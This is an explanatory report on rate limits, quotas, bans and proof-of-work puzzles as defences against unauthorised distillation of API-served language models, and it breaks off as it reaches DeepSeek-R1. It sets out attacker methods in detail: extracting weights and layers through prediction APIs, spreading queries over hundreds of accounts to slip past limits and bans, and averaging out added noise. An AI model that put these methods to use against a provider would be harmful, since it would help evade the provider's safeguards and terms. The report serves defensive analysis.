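# Query-rate limiting as a defence against knowledge distillation from deployed models

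## What is distillation through an API, and who attempts it?

Knowledge distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the leading AI laboratories routinely distil their own models for their customers.

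Distillation also works on somebody else's model. Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' servers, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a text, the prompt, and receives the model's answer, usually for a fee per token (a word or a fragment of a word). The customer never gets the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but can save the answers and train a student on those alone. Doing so when the provider's terms forbid it is unauthorised distillation. Security researchers class it as "model extraction" or "model stealing".

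One obvious defence against distillation is to limit queries. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens a customer may use in a short period, such as a minute, while a quota caps total use over a week or a month. How much either hinders distillation depends on what the attacker wants to copy and what they already have.

### From a question to a training pair

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The problem is to work out how many minutes a day Larry spends on his dog if he walks and plays with it for half an hour twice a day and feeds it for a fifth of an hour. The teacher's answer, leaving out some junk text that a defence under test had added, is that two half-hours make 60 minutes, a fifth of an hour is 12 minutes, and the total is 72. The attacker stores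 the question and this worked answer together as one training pair.

The attacker then collects thousands of pairs and applies supervised fine-tuning. The student is a model that can already produce text, and fine-tuning adjusts its weights so that the teacher's answer becomes more probable when the question comes first. Formally, for prompts $x$ with teacher answers $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers

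$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. Every token of the answer counts in this sum. So the worked solution is a much richer signal than a bare "72": as Libon and colleagues note, the student picks up how to decompose a problem as well as what to answer.

### Why attackers copy behaviour and not weights

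The idea that a paid prediction service leaks the model behind it is older than today's chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML, using models that they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims. Their simplest target was logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $\beta$, and converts the sum $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The services returned that probability along with the predicted class. Solving for $z$ gives

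$$w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, the weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ and $\beta$. Ask $d+1$ independent questions, solve the system, and the model is yours. For the two-class models in the study this took 41 queries on average. A model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents.

No provider could have stopped this attack with a rate limit, since a cap low enough to block 650 queries would also block most paying customers. Tramèr and colleagues instead tested limiting what the service returns. Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, raised the number of queries needed to attack multi-class regression models from about 260 to about 26,000. With the same restriction on small neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals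 on 99.16% of test inputs, and the researchers left open whether more queries would help.

Recovering weights in this way does not carry over to large language models. The equation-solving attacks needed roughly one query or more per unknown parameter, and a large language model has billions of parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also explains why no number of queries can identify the original weights of a common type of network, one with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that goes into a neuron by some $c > 0$ and dividing everything that comes out of it by $c$ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so many different sets of weights produce identical answers.

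Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an attacker can still recover part of a model. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector of length $h$ by a matrix to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while $h$ is a few thousand, so all the score vectors lie in a space of only $h$ dimensions. Once an attacker has collected more than $h$ of them, the number of independent directions stops growing, which reveals $h$. The same calculation yields the matrix, up to a linear transformation. The researchers extracted this whole layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. But the attack relied on an API that exposed token probabilities or let users shift the scores of chosen tokens, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told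 them. The attack also recovers only one layer, so an attacker who wants a working rival model gets much further by distillation, which needs only text.

### Capability and fidelity

A copy of behaviour can be good in two ways. Capability is how well the student solves tasks. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's. Jagielski and colleagues, who write "accuracy" where this report writes capability, define both as probabilities over a chosen distribution of inputs. For questions with a single right answer they come down to

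$$\text{capability} = \Pr[\text{student}(x) = \text{correct answer}], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[\text{student}(x) = \text{teacher}(x)].$$

Fidelity and capability differ whenever the teacher makes mistakes. If the teacher solves 90 of 100 problems, a student that reproduces all 100 of its answers, errors included, has perfect fidelity and a capability of 90%, while a student that solves all 100 has perfect capability and a fidelity of 90%. For open-ended text, exact agreement is too strict a standard, so fidelity must be scored by similarity, and the score depends on the similarity measure used.

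Which of the two matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the attacker wants the model's economic value, from reconnaissance, where the attacker studies a copy in order to attack the original. Fidelity matters for reconnaissance because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the teacher as well. It also seems to be the harder goal. They cite a proof that a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs a number of samples exponential in a network's depth to copy a deep random network faithfully. Trained networks are not random, so the proof suggests that copying them faithfully may be hard but does not establish it. A student's poor fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a defence has worked, since fidelity may be hard to achieve even without a defence and the attacker may not have wanted it.

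### The threat model (Q, D, P)

Claims about defences mean little until somebody says what the attacker can do. Libon and colleagues propose writing this down as a triple $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls that the attacker can make to the teacher. The data budget $D$ is the number of distinct prompts that the attacker has available. The interface profile $P$ describes what the API accepts, how the provider processes it and what comes back. Everything that the attacker does on their own computers, such as filtering answers or training the student, counts as free, because the provider has no control over it. (That is generous to an attacker with one graphics card, and about right for a large laboratory.)

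$Q$ and $D$ are different quantities, but most earlier evaluations treated them as one. Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of defences, tests them against a "naive attacker" who sends each prompt once and trains on all the answers unchanged. Jiang argues that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a cleverer one. This is right, but a defence that stops the naive attacker may still fail against a cleverer one, and a provider would like to know whether it will.

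Two attackers with 3,000 queries each can face different problems that a single "dataset size" would not distinguish. Suppose one has 1,000 prompts. She can send each prompt three times and keep the best answer, or resend only those that came back wrong. The other has a million prompts and has to choose which 3,000 to send. Both collect at most 3,000 answers, but the first attacker would have to use any further query to retry a prompt, while the second could send a new one.

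The two budgets also differ in what it takes to increase them. Sending more queries costs money and, where limits bind, the attacker must either wait or get round them. Adding prompts takes thought, because good ones that draw out a particular skill are laborious to write at scale. Jagielski and colleagues had already faced the problem of finding inputs for image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker could collect unlabelled pictures, and used part of a public set of 1.3 million.

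The most important difference for this report is that a rate limit affects $Q$ but not $D$. Its effect on $Q$ is indirect, because it limits the speed of querying and $Q$ is a total. Under the same limit, an attacker with a thousand accounts and a year can reach a much larger $Q$ than an attacker with one account and a week.

The interface profile settles how much the attacker learns from each query. Libon and colleagues divide it into three stages. On the input side, an API may accept only a prompt, or it may also take sampling settings, a running conversation, or a prefill (opening words that the model must continue from). Then comes the provider's own processing, such as safety filters or cutting off long answers. On the output side, the possibilities that matter most for distillation are these:

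- The final text, which practically every API returns.
- Token probabilities, which show how likely the teacher found the alternatives to each token it produced. They carry more information than the text alone, and many providers have restricted them.
- A reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI returns only summaries of these traces for its o-series models, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

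Providers can therefore reduce the value of each query as well as limit the number of queries. How much they gain by hiding the reasoning is less clear. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a realistic attacker follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. They report that, with this extra stage, data easily obtainable from current APIs improved students' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. If that holds widely, it also matters for $Q$, because an attacker can run the reinforcement learning on their own machines without querying the teacher again.

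Libon and colleagues applied their framework to one published defence and found that changing $Q$ or a single component of $P$ was enough to reverse the verdict on it.

### Three attackers

The first kind of attacker is a researcher with a small budget who wants a student that is good at one task, such as school mathematics. This attacker cares about capability and can usually wait a few days. The prompts come from public datasets, and $Q$ is often equal to $D$ or a small multiple of it. Most academic experiments are at this scale. Libon and colleagues used 5,231 GSM8K problems as their data budget. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared extraction methods at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with $P$ restricted to plain text, and measured capability and fidelity separately.

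A company that wants to copy one product feature is in a different position. For example, it may pay for a teacher to sort support tickets and draft replies, but prefer to run a small model of its own. Its customers write the prompts, so $D$ grows every day at no cost and comes from exactly the distribution the student will have to handle. Fidelity matters more here, because users will notice if the replies change. $Q$ may include no queries beyond those the company would have sent as an honest customer, so a rate limit high enough for the product to work also allows the distillation.

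Another kind of attacker is the well-funded laboratory that seeks broad ability in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It needs prompts across many domains, which makes $D$ a serious expense, and a $Q$ far beyond what one ordinary account would use. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three such laboratories in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. A laboratory of this kind can pay for many accounts and engineers, look for the route to the teacher with the most useful $P$, and afford reinforcement learning afterwards. Of the three kinds of attacker, it is the one a query limit has the best chance of disrupting, because it needs volume, but it is also the best equipped to get round the limit.

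### What the provider has to leave open

Tramèr and colleagues noted that an API modified to return less information must still be useful to honest applications. Query limits soon run into the same constraint, because honest customers also send many queries. A firm that summarises a document archive may send more in an afternoon than the researcher above sends in total. A provider that lowers its limits to catch distillers will block some of these customers. The share of legitimate requests or users that a defence wrongly blocks is its false positive rate.

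Distillation is hard to detect from individual prompts. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt distillers used, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic says this prompt may look benign on its own, but that tens of thousands of variations arriving across hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the distillation.

Distillation is not always against the rules. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids business customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with the company's products, "except for a Permitted Exception", and separately forbids them to circumvent rate limits. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business terms* lists two permitted uses of outputs: building models that classify or organise data, provided that customers do not distribute those models or sell them to third parties, and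 fine-tuning models that OpenAI itself offers. The July 2026 copy of OpenAI's consumer terms is stricter, forbidding all automatic extraction of output as well as its use to develop competing models. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the issue arises when someone takes outputs off the platform to create their own model, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content*.

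But the provider cannot observe that step, as Jiang explicitly assumes in the *DistillGuard* threat model. If two customers sent the same 10,000 prompts at the same speed, one to fine-tune a model inside OpenAI's service with permission and the other to train a competitor, a rate limit would slow them both equally.

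## How does a limit on queries turn into time and money?

Under a rate limit, a distiller can still get any single answer, but collecting many thousands takes longer or requires paying for more accounts to keep up the speed. The delay and the extra cost can be calculated once it is clear what providers count and how.

### The token bucket

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the page on which the company publishes its API limits, names the method it uses: the token bucket algorithm. The "tokens" in this name are units of allowance, which may stand for requests or for tokens of text. Morph's *Claude rate limits*, a software vendor's guide, describes how the method works, in four steps:

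1. Each customer has a counter, the bucket, with a maximum value $C$.
2. The counter rises at a constant rate $\rho$ until it reaches $C$. Unused allowance does not accumulate beyond that.
3. Each request lowers the counter by the amount it uses.
4. When the counter is too low, the API refuses the request with an error, and the customer has to wait for the counter to rise.

Over $t$ seconds, a customer can therefore use at most $C + \rho t$. The constant $C$ allows short bursts, and $\rho$ is the highest rate a customer can sustain.

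For example, Anthropic allows 400,000 output tokens per minute on Claude Opus 5.5 in its Start tier, the lowest of its standard customer levels. The bucket therefore refills at about 6,667 tokens a second. If it holds a full minute's allowance, as Morph assumes, a customer who has been idle can receive 50 answers of 8,000 tokens in one burst and another every 1.2 seconds after that. The bucket may be smaller, since Anthropic warns that it might enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second. Its size hardly matters to a distiller, because the refill supplies 576 million tokens a day and a full bucket adds less than 0.1% to that.

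### Requests, tokens, concurrent use and spending

Suppose an attacker wants 100,000 reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each, or 800 million tokens. The attacker's account faces several limits at once, and some slow collection far more than others.

A request limit caps the number of calls, whatever their length. The Start tier allows 4,000 requests per minute on Opus 5.5, so if this were the only limit, the attacker could send all 100,000 prompts in 25 minutes. But a limit of 400,000 output tokens per minute allows only 50 traces of 8,000 tokens each minute, so collecting all the traces takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. An attacker who wants one-word labels from a classifier would reach the request limit first.

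Anthropic limits input tokens separately from output tokens and does not count input that it reads from a cache (a store of text it has already processed). A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80% of them are cached. This seldom matters for collecting reasoning traces, because the questions are short and the answers are long.

Concurrency limits cap how many requests can be in progress at the same time. If $c$ requests run at once and each takes $s$ seconds, the customer gets $c/s$ answers per second. With 100 requests at once and 100 seconds per trace, the attacker gets one trace a second and needs 28 hours for the whole collection. Google limits batch use of its Gemini models to 100 concurrent requests. Each batch request can contain a large file of prompts, which Google works through when it has capacity, so Google also caps the tokens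 waiting in the queue. In July 2026, the cap for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 5 million tokens in the lowest paid tier and 1 billion in the highest. Anthropic instead limits the number of queued prompts, and lets a Start customer put up to 100,000 in a single batch, which is the attacker's entire collection.

A spending limit caps how much a customer can spend, usually per month, so it works as a quota. Of the four, it matters most here.

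### Limits and prices in late 2026

Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 in November 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the more expensive Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page listed that model, the company's most capable, at $10 and $50 in October. Both companies halve the price for batch use. According to *Rate limits*, OpenAI sorts customers into tiers much as Anthropic does.

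The table applies these figures to the 800 million tokens, using standard prices and excluding the cost of the prompts. The last two columns each show how long one account would take if that column's limit were the only one.

| Provider, tier and model | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap | Time under the token limit | Time under the spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start, Opus 5.5 | 400,000 (output) | $500 | 33 hours | 32 months |
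| Anthropic, Build, Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 (output) | $1,000 | 13 hours | 16 months |
| Anthropic, Scale, Opus 5.5 | 2,000,000 (output) | $200,000 | 7 hours | no wait |
| OpenAI, Build, Astra | 1,000,000 | $500 | 13 hours | 80 months |
| OpenAI, Launch, Astra | 4,000,000 | $5,000 | 3 hours | 8 months |
| OpenAI, Grow, Astra | 40,000,000 | $200,000 | 20 minutes | no wait |

(The shortest times are theoretical. Anthropic calls its limits maximum allowed usage and guarantees no minimum, and both companies also limit how fast traffic may rise. OpenAI's rule of thumb is at most 50% every 15 minutes above 1 million input tokens per minute, so growing from 1 million to 40 million would take about two and a half hours.)

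In the lower tiers, the rate limit is almost irrelevant to distillation because the spending cap is hundreds of times tighter. In the top tier, neither limit stops a single account from collecting everything within a day or so. This fits OpenAI's stated reasons for having rate limits, which are to prevent abuse such as floods of requests, share capacity fairly and manage the load on its servers. A customer who buys 800 million tokens at a steady pace interferes with none of these aims.

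An OpenAI organisation moves to the top tier automatically once it has bought $500 of credit in total, which raises its monthly limit from $5,000 to $200,000. A distiller about to spend $40,000 on Astra's answers would buy that much credit anyway. Google's third tier requires $1,000 of past spending and also 30 days since the first successful payment. Its lowest paid tier has a billing cap of $250 and, depending on the customer's billing history, a limit of $10 in any ten minutes. Anthropic bases tiers on usage history and account standing without publishing thresholds. It may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. A waiting period is a bigger obstacle to an attacker than a purchase threshold, because the attacker has to wait again each time the provider bans an account.

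### Collection time

Let $N$ be the number of outputs the attacker collects, $l$ their average length in tokens, $K$ the number of accounts working at the same time, and $r$ the tokens that one account can obtain per day. The attacker needs $Nl$ tokens and receives $Kr$ a day, so

$$\text{collection time} = \frac{N\,l}{K\,r}.$$

$N$ counts every output the attacker pays for, including those they later discard, so it is the part of the query budget $Q$ that they use. An attacker who keeps only half the outputs needs twice the $N$ of one who keeps them all.

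The daily allowance $r$ comes from whichever limit is tightest. With $R$ requests per minute, $W$ output tokens per minute, a monthly spending cap $B$ and a price $p$ per token,

$$r = \min\left(1440\,R\,l,\;\; 1440\,W,\;\; \frac{B}{30\,p}\right).$$

A concurrency limit, if there is one, adds a fourth term. For a Start account on Opus 5.5, the three terms are about 46 billion, 576 million and 830,000 tokens a day. So 1 million tokens a day is a fair round figure for a new account, though an established account may get hundreds of times more.

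At 1 million tokens a day per account, an attacker with one account needs 800 days to collect the 800 million tokens, and an attacker with 100 accounts needs 8 days. The tokens cost $16,000 at $20 per million in both cases, because splitting the purchase across accounts doesn't change the price per token.

The batch discount lowers the attacker's bill to $8,000 and, where a spending cap sets $r$, doubles the number of tokens each account can buy per month. Providers offer the discount to customers who can wait for their answers, as a distiller usually can.

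### Collection cost

Accounts also cost something. Let $a$ be the cost of obtaining one, including whatever the attacker spends on verification and payment details. If the provider never bans anybody, the attacker needs $K$ accounts. If it bans each account after $m$ tokens, the attacker needs at least $Nl/m$ of them over the whole collection. Taking the larger number,

$$\text{cost} = N\,l\,p + a \cdot \max\left(K,\; \frac{N\,l}{m}\right).$$

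Suppose an account costs $50 and yields 2 million tokens before the provider bans it. The attacker then needs 400 accounts, which cost $20,000 on top of the $16,000 for tokens. Without bans, the attacker would have needed only 100 accounts, at a cost of $5,000.

Bans raise the cost here, but they slow the collection only if the attacker has to wait for replacement accounts. Each account lasts two days. If the attacker replaces each one immediately, 100 accounts are always running and the collection still takes 8 days. If a replacement takes a day, each of the 100 slots uses four accounts with three one-day gaps between them, and the collection takes 11 days. The attacker could also run all 400 accounts at once and finish in two days for the same $36,000.

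A ban also has to come before the attacker has collected enough data. With 100 accounts, each has to collect only 8 million tokens, so a ban after 9 million adds no time or expense. With more accounts, the attacker needs fewer tokens from each, so the provider has to act sooner.

### What each measure changes

These formulas treat time and cost separately, but an attacker with a deadline can trade one for the other. If the collection must finish within $T$ days, an account can deliver at most $rT$ tokens by then, and at most $m$ before a ban. It therefore yields the smaller of the two, and the cost becomes

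$$\text{cost} = N\,l\left(p + \frac{a}{\min(r\,T,\; m)}\right).$$

In the worked case, with $T = 8$ days, the fraction is $25 per million tokens, so the attacker effectively pays $45 per million tokens, compared with $20 for an honest customer.

By the formula, a rate limit raises such an attacker's costs only when it is below $m/T$, which here is 250,000 tokens a day. At 1 million tokens a day, an account could collect 8 million tokens in eight days, but it is banned after 2 million, so the attacker already has to buy 400 accounts. If the provider halves the limit, the attacker can run 200 accounts at a time instead of 100, at no extra cost. Lowering the limit while it stays above $m/T$ therefore inconveniences only honest customers and attackers who cannot get more accounts.

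The other measures change the attacker's cost immediately. Doubling the token price raises the bill from $36,000 to $52,000, but it also doubles the price for every honest customer. Doubling the cost of an account, for instance by requiring better proof of identity, raises the bill to $56,000, as does banning accounts after 1 million tokens instead of 2 million. Both of these mainly affect people who need many accounts. Hiding the reasoning traces instead lowers $l$, so the attacker pays less but also gets less to train on.

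Sums like these are unlikely to deter a large laboratory. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost over $60 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Distillation does not replace all of that work, since the student usually starts from an already trained model, but $36,000 is still negligible in such a budget. It may be prohibitive for a researcher with a small grant.

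A large laboratory may, however, be more vulnerable to delay. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company trying to catch up with a competitor may need to gather its data and finish training quickly. If it used one account, it would have to query at a high rate, which would make it comparatively easy to detect and restrict. It can avoid this by spreading its queries over hundreds of accounts. By this argument, rate limits have the modest effect of forcing an attacker in a hurry to split its queries across accounts. Whether that helps depends on whether the provider can link the accounts.

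### Heavy users and false positives

A provider could try to make $r$ so small that even an attacker with 100 accounts would need a year. Solving the time formula for $r$ gives about 22,000 tokens a day, enough for fewer than three of the attacker's traces. That limit would also constrain honest customers. Anthropic's pricing example is an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 that produces 15,000 output tokens, so a programmer working at that pace would reach the cap after about an hour and a half.

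With such a limit, the attacker would need about 4,560 accounts, costing $228,000, to finish in 8 days. But the provider would already have lost almost all of its business customers.

The threshold of 250,000 tokens a day from the worked case would suit a single programmer better, allowing nearly 17 hours of coding at the same pace. But providers set API limits per organisation or project, and an organisation may have a thousand programmers. If each works with the model for two hours a day, the organisation receives 30 million output tokens daily and passes the attacker's 800 million in under 27 days without distilling anything.

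The usual solution is to give established customers higher limits, as the tier systems already do. Honest new customers with a large job to do at once, such as a firm with a document archive to summarise, then have to wait, ask for an exception or go to another provider.

Wang and colleagues also point out that heavy legitimate use and distributed extraction can overlap in both the number and content of queries, so when detecting extraction, providers keep their false positive rates low and let some abuse through. They study APIs that return a score for each possible answer, and propose that the provider keep serving a suspicious account but add random noise to its scores. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query $M$ times and averaging the scores, which divides the variance by $M$. Cutting the variance to a tenth takes ten queries per input, which multiplies $N$ in the formulas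 above by ten, and with it both the time and the token bill. If the provider makes the noise a fixed function of the input, repeating the exact query does not reduce it.

Wang and colleagues prove this only for recovering the clean scores of a single input. If it held for distillation as a whole, it would be far more effective than adjusting $r$, but a student learns from many inputs together and may average out much of the noise without repeating any queries. Wang and colleagues say that a lower bound on the queries needed for extraction remains an open problem. Their proof also does not cover an attacker who trains on ordinary text.

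### Flat-rate subscriptions

A chat subscription charges a fixed monthly fee $f$ instead of the per-token price assumed so far, and additional answers cost nothing up to the plan's usage limit. An attacker who extracts $u$ tokens in a month pays an effective price of $f/u$ per token, which falls as $u$ grows.

As a hypothetical example, if a $20 plan let a determined user extract 10 million tokens a month, the price would be $2 per million, a tenth of the Opus 5.5 price. The 800 million tokens would then cost $1,600 in fees instead of $16,000. The provider can offer such a plan because most subscribers use much less than they could, while a distiller uses the full allowance.

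Bans recover a good part of the difference. If the provider closes each account after 2 million tokens, the attacker has paid a full month's fee for a fifth of a month's output. Each account also costs $50 to obtain, so 400 accounts cost $28,000 in total, compared with $36,000 through the API. With subscriptions, the provider therefore relies on usage limits and misuse detection for protection, rather than on the price of tokens. Subscriptions also offer a less convenient $P$, since the product is made for people typing into a window.

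ChatGPT subscriptions and the API are metered separately. According to Dodo Payments' *OpenAI Billing Explained*, a ChatGPT Plus, Pro or Business subscription includes no API usage, and API credit does not raise the limits of a ChatGPT plan. Some business plans combine a subscription with metering. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes monthly limits for individual users and a control on usage beyond the workspace's shared credit. These controls protect an organisation from unexpected bills, but its own administrators manage them, so an organisation that intends to distil a model can set the limits as high as its plan allows.

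### Charging in computation

A provider can also make users spend computing time on queries. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed that users solve a computational puzzle before they can read the model's answer. The puzzle is easy while an account's queries look ordinary and becomes harder as the account appears to extract more information than an ordinary user would.

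Dziedzic and colleagues used HashCash, a puzzle best known from its role in Bitcoin. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending to add to it so that a standard scrambling function (a hash) returns a number beginning with $k$ zero bits. There is no known shortcut, so the computer tries endings at random and needs $2^k$ attempts on average. The server checks the solution with a single hash. Each further zero bit doubles the expected work. The original HashCash counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each further zero multiplies the work by 16, so they switched to binary to control the difficulty more finely.

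Setting the difficulty takes several steps:

1. The provider trains many auxiliary models on its own training data (250 or 50 in the experiments) and lets them vote on the answer to each query. When nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. When they disagree it reveals more, and the query receives a higher "privacy cost".
2. From the records of legitimate users, the provider estimates the total privacy cost to expect after any given number of queries.
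3. It takes the difference $x$ between this expectation and the account's actual total, and sets the puzzle time with an exponential function, $1.0075^x$ in the experiments. The researchers chose this base so that an ordinary user's total time would at most double.
4. A second fitted model converts the desired time into a number of zero bits.

The experiments covered classifiers of small images. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, with the slowdown worked out from the reported times:

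| Who queries, and with what | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Slowdown | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, relevant images | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 1.2× | 65.7% |
| MixMatch, relevant images | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 1.2× | 91.7% |
| Knockoff, images from another dataset | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 174× | 87.8% |
| DataFree, synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9× | 87.2% |

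On the two other datasets in the main results, attacks with unrelated images ran about 40 and 290 times slower, while ordinary users were slowed by at most 14%. The defence clearly distinguishes unusual queries from usual ones. But the MixMatch attack, which made the best copy in the table with the fewest queries, was slowed proportionally no more than an ordinary user. MixMatch needs relevant images, and it combines the teacher's answers with further images that the attacker never sends to the teacher. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge this result and reply that such images may not be feasible to collect. That reply is less reassuring for language models, because distillers already have relevant material, such as public problem sets and a company's own support tickets.

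The slowdown also seems less of an obstacle when converted to dollars. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container in which its models can run code. At that rate, the Knockoff attacker's 24 hours would cost $1.20, although renting comparable hardware elsewhere may cost more. The provider could make every puzzle harder, but ordinary users would also wait longer. An attacker can also reduce the delay by solving many puzzles in parallel on rented machines.

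An attacker can keep the puzzles easy by splitting queries across many accounts, because the difficulty depends on the total privacy cost each account has built up. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Knockoff exceeded the expected privacy cost by 2,725 units over 10,000 queries, or about 0.27 per query. If the attacker spread those queries evenly over 100 accounts, each would exceed it by only about 27 units, and the puzzles would get harder by a factor of just $1.0075^{27}$, or about 1.2.

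Dziedzic and colleagues answer that an attacker must still solve the puzzles for every account. This is true, but the puzzles would be easy. Their better suggestion is to base each puzzle's difficulty on the current query alone, not on a running total, so that a revealing query gets an equally hard puzzle from any account. They left implementing and assessing this to future work. It could restore some of the slowdown for attackers who send unrelated or synthetic images. It would not help against MixMatch, whose queries look ordinary both individually and in total, and it would give an honest user with unusual images puzzles as hard as an attacker's from the first query.

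## Does training on a model's outputs copy its ability or only its style?

Making queries slow or expensive protects a provider only if the answers would have helped an imitator. The evidence on whether they do changed between 2023 and 2025. Early student models copied a teacher's style quickly and cheaply but gained little of its knowledge. Later ones, trained on long reasoning traces, came close to their teacher's performance in mathematics and programming.

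### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023, a group at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). Starting from 175 human-written instructions and answers, the group prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write similar instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 training pairs for less than $500, and the fine-tuning cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from the two models without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

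Later that month, LMSYS, a university team, published *Vicuna* (2023). The team fine-tuned the larger LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, and the training cost about $300. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team advertised this as more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The training conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their own chats. LMSYS therefore sent the teacher no queries to collect its training data ($Q = 0$), so no rate limit could have hindered the collection.

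Both teams admitted weaknesses. Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the city has not been the capital since 1974. Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers in mathematics and coding.

### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such students were as good as they looked. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. For broad imitation, they collected public conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The researchers also ran three standard benchmarks: MMLU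 (exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But broad imitation did not improve benchmark scores over the base model's, and more data sometimes lowered them.

The students learned the style of ChatGPT's answers without gaining its capability. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's outputs and 81% of the time after 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expertise or much time can easily mistake this similarity in style for capability.

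Imitating one narrow task worked better than imitating ChatGPT broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and trained separate students on these alone. LLaMA 13B's score on the benchmark rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad dataset, which was more than ten times as large, lowered the score from 20 to 15. LLaMA 7B rose from 17 to 22 with the narrow data and fell to 10 with the broad data.

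The student probably learned few new facts from this, because 6,000 questions cover very little of Wikipedia. Part of the gain may come from format, because the benchmark credits only exact matches and the narrow dataset had answers a few words long, while the broad one taught the student to chat. Gudibande and colleagues favour the view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it gained in pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text. LLaMA's pre-training used about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the largest imitation dataset.

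They concluded that broad imitation would need data on nearly that scale, and that an open developer would do better to improve the base model. In their tests, larger base models scored steadily higher, while extra imitation data did nothing. They gave two reasons the conclusion might not hold: they had tried only simple ways of collecting data, and they had not used the teacher for reinforcement learning.

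### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and six smaller student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained all seven.

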